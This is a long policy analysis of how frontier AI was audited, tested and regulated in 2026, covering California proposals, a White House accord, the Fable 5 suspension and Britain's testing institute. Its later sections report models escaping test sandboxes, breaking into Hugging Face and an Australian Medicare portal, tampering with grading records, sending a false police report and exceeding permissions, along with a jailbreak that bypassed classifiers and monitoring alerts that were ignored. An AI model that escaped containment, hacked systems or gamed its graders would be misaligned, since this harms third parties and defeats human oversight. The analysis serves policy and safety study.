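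The plan also addresses who picks the auditor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want California to consider having state officials assign evaluations, instead of letting AI companies hire their own auditors. This is the part of the plan closest to the Gujarat experiment.

Developers would apparently still pay the audit fees, and they would also pay a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Taxing audits is an odd way to raise the money, because it gives companies a reason to buy less auditing. A levy on developers' revenue would avoid this problem.

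Other recommendations would shorten SB 53's main deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. None of the recommendations is binding without legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

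### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a much lighter approach. The one-page accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has four layers of control.

In the first layer, the company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for chemical, biological and hacking risks. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor, and makes sure that managers act on them.

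The board committee could matter more than it sounds, because directors can overrule managers. Managers under pressure to release a model may ignore an auditor, as managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored their industry's reviewers. But directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late. As National Law Review points out, the accord doesn't specify what the committee should do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

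The companies agreed at the 3 December meeting to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement reported by CNA. By the same date, they will announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

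Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. An auditor hired in December might help write the standards and then assess its own advice a few months later. AB 1405 would forbid this in a covered audit if the auditor had materially designed the controls, but the accord has no such rule.

According to National Law Review, the accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how auditors should test or what they must report. PYMNTS notes that under the accord, companies don't have to publish the results and face no penalties. A company could receive a critical report, keep it private and truthfully announce that it had completed an audit.

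| | Gujarat experiment | California's 2026 laws | California's November plan | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes | No, but signatories have promised one |
| Who picks the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer | Possibly state officials | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool | Usually the developer | The developer, plus a surcharge | The developer |
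| Who receives the findings? | The pollution board | The developer | State regulators | The developer's board |
| What happens to a bad auditor? | Repeat checks expose errors; accuracy affects pay | The state can remove it from the register or withdraw its approval | The state can revoke its licence | The developer can replace it |

Supporters see the lack of detail as an advantage. The Cato Institute argues that developers can choose a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that audits may reveal faults before they cause harm. After an accident, the reports could help a court tell recklessness from bad luck. This is a fair argument for audits, but a court can rely on a report in this way only if the auditor was competent and had seen enough evidence.

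Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, said that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". National Law Review takes a middle position, considering the accord more important as a model for regulation than as a regulation. It notes that the accord's text says it may "make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Congress could keep the four layers and add rules on who may audit, what they must test and who sees the results. The accord would then be a reasonable first draft of a law, though voluntary promises can also reduce the political pressure to pass one.

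The companies' plan to develop standards together could also expose them to antitrust claims. Competitors who agree to limit what they sell may be breaking the law, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared testing method is easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases, but companies would face less legal risk in discussing standards if a public authority requested or supervised the work.

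### Could the FTC enforce the promises?

The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish broken commitments. To do so, the FTC would probably rely on its power to act against deceptive business practices, because a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out may be deceiving its customers.

The theory works best for specific promises. If a company is required to answer, anyone can establish whether it hired an auditor by 31 December. Proving that its controls weren't "robust" is far harder, because the accord doesn't define the word. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for businesses that buy AI for sensitive work than for people who use a free chatbot.

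The penalties would probably come late. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, agreed to a privacy order that took effect in 2012, and paid $5 billion in 2019 over claims that it had violated the order. Seven years is too slow for frontier AI, although an order could give regulators definite terms to enforce when the company releases its next model.

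Political control makes the outcome harder to predict. Crowell & Moring lists the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, among the four leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. He may be reluctant to sue companies over an accord that the president promotes. The Cato Institute worries instead that the administration could use vague commitments to punish companies it dislikes, with little need to justify itself. Both problems arise because no written criteria define a breach.

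State attorneys general can also sue over broken promises, as California's has done with OpenAI, whatever view the White House takes of the accord.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer for long periods and watch how it trains, tests and uses its models. Most audits take place at intervals, and a company can prepare for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He committed Anthropic to accepting third-party evaluators without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would do the same.

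Placing inspectors inside AI companies would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping resident inspectors at every US reactor. An inspector who is there every day can notice that staff are ignoring an alarm or that managers have shortened a test. At an AI company, inspectors would help most with models used internally before release, which an outside tester may never see.

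But resident inspectors work for a public agency that can shut down a reactor, whereas a developer that invites an evaluator in can also ask them to leave. Long stays also increase the risk of capture, so rotating evaluators between companies would be wise. The pledges would mean much more if companies had to give public reasons for removing an evaluator, and if the evaluator could contact a regulator directly.

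Newsom took up the idea within a week. In his September order, he asked whether California should require every large frontier developer to host state-approved verifiers to carry out periodic audits and evaluations on site. The November plan calls for testing at every stage of a model's development, which would be difficult without some on-site access. The state hasn't approved any verifiers yet, because the criteria aren't due until May 2027. Any evaluators who start before then will work on terms they negotiate with the developer. The White House accord requires an outside auditor but doesn't require the auditor to work inside the company.

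### Who can do this work today?

The organisations that could audit frontier developers fall roughly into two groups. Small specialist organisations test the models themselves. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help, Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their developers, and others specialise in biology or hacking. Established audit and certification firms know how to check a large company's procedures but have less experience of dangerous AI capabilities.

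The second kind of work has already begun. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that the certification firm Schellman had certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification shows that a company has procedures for identifying and controlling risks, but not that a particular model is safe, just as PIP's certified quality system didn't show what was in its implants. A good audit under the accord would probably need both kinds of organisation.

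Auditors' access varies a great deal. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues compare three types. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter prompts and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, for example to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals conceal. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as training data, design documents and the company's own test results. An auditor judging internal controls needs a lot of this last type, because a model's answers to prompts can't show who has permission to stop a training run.

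A developer can cooperate with an outside evaluator and still control what the evaluator publishes. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. This helped METR judge whether the test results were misleading. In return, METR had to get approval for its public report from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR disclosed the condition, but readers couldn't tell whether it had affected the text.

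METR says it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Yet one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. An evaluator that annoys a developer may not get to test its next model, which could hurt a specialist organisation as much as losing a fee. Besides money from a central pool, the auditor would need a legal right to see the next model, whatever it had written about the last one.

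## How have the US and British governments used their influence over new models?

Government testers, like private auditors, usually see a new model only because its developer lets them. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch, and then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It had published no safety standard against which either model could be tested. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has considerable technical skill but can't legally demand access to a model or delay a release.

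### The executive order of 2 June

On its first day in office, the Trump administration cancelled a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests to the government. Its approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic gave a small group of organisations a model called Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

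Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before this first limited release, the public could wait considerably longer. Mondaq says that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days and that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

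The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also gives CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, no role of its own. The Commerce Department takes part through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and only as one of several bodies the lead departments must consult.

Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. This is narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described, because it only stops officials from using the section as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

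### How Anthropic lost and regained Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive security work.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

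On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

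Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It added that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

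On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the company made these promises in exchange for the lifting of the controls. Lutnick's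 announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an official evaluation of the risk the models now posed.

### Was there a good security case?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If this is right, the bypass gave foreign spies nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

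The case for acting rests more on what officials knew on 12 June. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and Anthropic itself considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Once somebody had bypassed part of the safeguards, officials could not immediately know how much more the method could bypass. Customers would lose time and money during a few days offline, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid might do lasting damage. A short suspension was therefore defensible even though the bypass turned out to be minor.

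Nearly three weeks is harder to justify, as is a restriction based on nationality. That restriction would have stopped a British hospital from using the model to look for flaws in its own software, while a foreign intelligence service could probably have used an American's account.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a congresswoman asked about claims that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied basing the decision on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had assessed the risks itself and that CAISI does this work. The government hasn't published any such assessment of Fable 5, so outsiders can't check whether it supported the order.

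Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
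- how easily somebody could discover it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A scale like this would be a useful technical standard, and developers are well placed to write it. But they shouldn't be the only ones to score their own models, because a low score could keep a profitable product on sale. A public authority would also need to decide which score justifies a suspension.

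### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries and on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power under the 2018 law.

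The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a person who prompts Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or source code. BIS has traditionally treated this kind of cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 support that view, and that Congress has been considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

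The department could answer that a foreign company might use distillation to copy a model, sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States don't cover finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

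The rule on military intelligence also fits the order poorly, because the rule concerns countries such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Members of Congress asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary.

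A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department dropped the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Doubts about the department's authority made little practical difference, because a developer facing criminal penalties can't easily wait for a judge. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day.

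### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government what the models could do, and officials asked the company, without ordering it, to start with a small group. On 26 June, OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was beginning with trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. It added that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

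Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer.

CAISI then carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the company a green light, and GPT-5.6 was due to launch publicly two days later. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted."

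| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody at first; approved organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | Partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government |
| Public access | Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Planned for 9 July |
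| Published safety standard | None | None |

The official was right that OpenAI didn't legally need permission. But the company agreed to the limits two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models overnight, so the request carried an obvious, if unstated, threat. Kessler came close to stating it in July, when he was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate and replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

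In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, regulators also start with persuasion backed by harsher powers, but the firm knows what it must do to avoid the next step. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 hadn't crossed the most serious cyber threshold in its safety framework, but the government still asked for a limited release without publishing a threshold of its own.

### Licensing without requirements

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, thinks the June order created a de facto licensing system. His main complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* is that nobody, including the administration, knows how to get a licence. He argues that without a standard to apply, officials would refuse every request for a general release. Ball says the essay does not represent OpenAI's views, officially or unofficially.

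Ball considers the concerns about catastrophic risk legitimate, says he raised them inside the White House, and blames officials and outside allies who spent a year playing them down. But he objects to the cost of handling the risk this way. Developers recover much of what they spend on a model in the first few months, before competitors catch up, so even a few weeks' delay is expensive. Companies are also building data centres for a worldwide market, and wouldn't build them to serve a hundred approved customers.

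He also makes two arguments about safety. Developers learn how well safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do if it is kept from the public. And if only the government and a few powerful companies have the best AI, the public will find it harder to see or resist what they do with it.

Ball's prediction was too pessimistic. Fable 5 was back within about a week of his essay, and GPT-5.6 was cleared for general release soon after. His criticism still holds, because both companies negotiated in private, and a third developer would learn little from their experience about what it had to do. A large company can send engineers to Washington for weeks, but a small one may not be able to, and neither has a formal way to appeal. An official who disliked a company could also treat it more harshly without having to explain why.

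Developers learn things from large-scale use that tests miss, but it also exposes people to any undetected problems. A gradual release to a varied group of users would provide some of the same information at lower risk. If release is gradual, the government should say in advance how long the limited stage will last and what would extend it.

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted government control in principle, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Co-regulation requires roughly the same arrangement.

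### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

The administration completed its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House had not released the framework itself, which is unclassified, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September, and it doesn't appear to have done so since.

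The government has good reasons to keep its test questions and detailed thresholds secret. Developers could train their models on the questions, and an enemy might learn from the thresholds which attacks American officials fear most. But the government could safely publish how long a review takes, which officials make the decision and how a developer can challenge it. China has published pass marks for its chatbots, and the European Commission has published its procedure for demanding access to a model. The three companies that saw the American draft have an advantage over competitors and the public, who can't tell whether the framework requires too much or too little.

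Other federal guidance has been more open. In October, CAISI (under its new name), the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the document. The agencies can therefore produce public technical guidance on frontier AI with outside help, even when the subject involves national security.

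The government also needs people who can apply a standard once it exists, but the administration sidelined its civilian experts during the months when it most needed them. Ball writes that CAISI hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. He adds that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and couldn't communicate with other agencies. CAISI later tested both Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6, so it was clearly working again by late June.

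### When the government wants fewer limits

Governments can use public purchasing to encourage developers to meet a safety standard, but they can also use it to remove a developer's own restrictions. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. The department demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

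On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Anthropic posed a "significant supply chain risk". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and contractors could not use them in work for the department. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

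Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when a federal judge, Rita Lin, set aside the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk under one law. That law applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that openly enforcing the terms of a contract did not fit that description. She also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

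On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its reasons don't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest and open restrictions as this kind of risk.

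The ruling applies to Defense Department work and doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The department had a reasonable argument that elected governments and the law should decide what soldiers and spies may do. A private company has no democratic authority over lawful operations, and commanders need to know that software will work when they need it. However, the department could have met these concerns by buying a different model. Restricting what its contractors use went further, because it could cost Anthropic business with companies that did not object to its terms.

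The majority's reasoning could also apply well beyond surveillance and weapons. Developers train nearly all their models to refuse some requests, such as help with cyberattacks, and the armed forces may have lawful reasons to want that help. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, the department could apply the same label to safeguards that state laws or developers' own safety frameworks rely on. A developer that wants defence contracts therefore has a financial reason to promise fewer such safeguards.

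Within four months, one federal department penalised Anthropic for restricting its models too much, and another restricted those models because their safeguards seemed too weak. The two demands don't strictly conflict, since a government might want a powerful tool for itself and strict limits for everyone else. But they suggest that a developer can't satisfy the federal government simply by adding or removing safeguards.

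### Britain's voluntary access

The British government set up its institute in November 2023, at the time of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there that governments should help test new models before release, but they accepted no legal duty to allow this testing. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the large developers had not yet given the institute access to their models before release.

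Cooperation then improved. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. They found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards. Anthropic had already released the model by the time the findings appeared, and it stayed on the market. Less concern made sense because the model was far less capable than Fable 5, but the comparison shows that governments can react very differently to similar test results when no standard links those results to decisions.

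British testers also worked on Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the institute, the US government, private organisations and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the work the institute did or what it found.

Developers have practical reasons to accept this kind of testing. A skilled outsider can find weaknesses before criminals do, and Anthropic has credited British and American government testers with discoveries that led it to change its safeguards. The institute has a much larger budget than CAISI and can offer developers more expertise. Companies may also speak more freely to testers who can't punish them.

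The disadvantage is that a company can decline to share a model, or share it too late for the institute to test it properly. The institute can complain in public, but like METR, it would then risk losing access to the next model.

Voluntary access also depends on the US government. Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, so on its face it applied to the British institute's staff, even though they had helped to test the model's safeguards. British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and the British government had no formal part in the decisions to suspend and restore it.

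British ministers have considered giving the institute a legal basis. After Labour won the 2024 election, the government said it would seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he wanted to make the voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government postponed the bill several times and had not introduced it by the end of 2025.

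Independence from ministers would protect the institute from the kind of interference that CAISI has suffered, but developers could still refuse to hand over their models. A legal duty to give access would prevent that, at least for companies that want to sell in Britain. A developer could respond by launching later there, and British customers might then blame the institute for the delay. The risk seems worth taking if the law sets a short, fixed period for testing, because developers could plan for it and the institute would no longer need their permission to test.

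## What did the incidents of 2026 show about developers' own controls?

Between April and September 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training got into computer systems without permission. Government testers and outside auditors mostly examine a model around its release, so in these cases the developers were supervising themselves.

| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | When the developer knew | When an authority heard | When the public learned |
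|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Early alerts from 27 June; made the link on 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| OpenAI: escape during training | 20 September | OpenAI | 20 September | Unclear | By 25 September |
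| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | Unclear | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic: false report to police | July | Unclear | By October | Unclear | October |

Anthropic's three breaches happened during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. In the other Anthropic case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The first two cases have the most complete dates because OpenAI published a long report on one and an Australian senator obtained government documents on the other.

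OpenAI found two of its three cases itself, but Hugging Face, the victim, was first to detect the most serious one.

### The alarms before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with its product safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and many of the models tried to find the answers elsewhere. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because it seemed likely to hold the solutions.

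OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw a model using the internet when it shouldn't have, and posting on a message board the models had set up. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same kind of hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July led staff to discover that models had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the models were back on the internet the next day.

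On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until three days later, after another alert.

The monitoring partly worked, because it raised alarms before the breach, but the response was weaker. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't recognise the significance of the models' messages to one another. A technical standard that required only monitoring would have done little to prevent this. It would also have to specify which alarms stop a test automatically and who may restart it, much as a HACCP plan sets out what a meat plant should do when a reading goes over the limit.

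OpenAI also had a useful control that it wasn't using in its own research. After the breach, it took a system that reviews risky actions in one of its products and ran it on records of the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and already knew what it was looking for, so the results may overstate how well the system works. Even so, they suggest that the company supervised models more closely when customers used them than when its own researchers did, although the research models had fewer safeguards.

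### Twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach

When OpenAI asked a model to research medical spending, the model broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching billions of old test and training runs. It didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days after that and 83 days after the breach.

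A legal deadline for reporting normally starts when a company discovers an incident, so it could have shortened only the second delay, between discovery and disclosure. Shortening the first delay, before discovery, would have required better monitoring. In the Hugging Face case, almost all the delay came before discovery. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later.

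OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He apologised and said it was better to give notice with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, and had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, though intense public scrutiny gave the company a strong reason to act quickly.

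The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed its notice to an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency that runs Medicare rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A public authority can have its own reasons to keep an incident quiet. A reporting law should name one office that reads reports at all hours and set a deadline for informing the public.

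### Did any law require a report?

No reporting law clearly covered either of OpenAI's main cases. Australia had no mandatory scheme for AI incidents. California's reporting deadline applies to a narrow list of critical incidents, and neither breach is known to have injured anyone. The closest clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring. OpenAI found that some models had tried to tamper with their records to fool the software that graded them. But it said these attempts hadn't affected the logs its monitors saw, and that there was little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this meets California's definition.

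In Europe, the dispute over whether the AI Act covers a model in testing makes the duty to report equally uncertain. Legislators in several places wrote reporting rules mainly for disasters and released products, but the first serious cases were break-ins by models under test, with limited damage.

President Trump's AI task force has since told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. Infobae also cites an Ars Technica report that OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some notices. The instruction to report immediately is stricter than any of the state deadlines, but a task force can't create a legal penalty for ignoring it.

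### What the companies stopped without an order

Both companies also took steps that no authority had required. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped the tests involved and then all work on the research model that had done most of the damage. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes that pause to the breach and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

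Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Six months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. A company can evidently be more cautious in practice than its framework requires, but it can also be less cautious.

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways a model could get out. They found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart about three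 weeks later, on 23 October.

During this pause, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had shown that the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

This is evidence in favour of developers' own controls, because pauses are expensive. OpenAI says that securing its research has caused "great cost and delays", and withholding a finished model costs more than publishing a promise. The chemical companies in Responsible Care, by contrast, could keep their promises almost for free.

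But in each case the company itself decided when the danger had passed. In its statement about the September pause, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that was difficult to exploit, or one that monitors would notice too late. An outside body with the test results might have reached the same decision, but nobody outside the company had to agree before training resumed.

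A competitor could also have kept training throughout. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the two companies' leaders cited their own pauses while calling for stricter rules. They therefore seem to accept that voluntary pauses aren't enough.

### How independent was the investigation?

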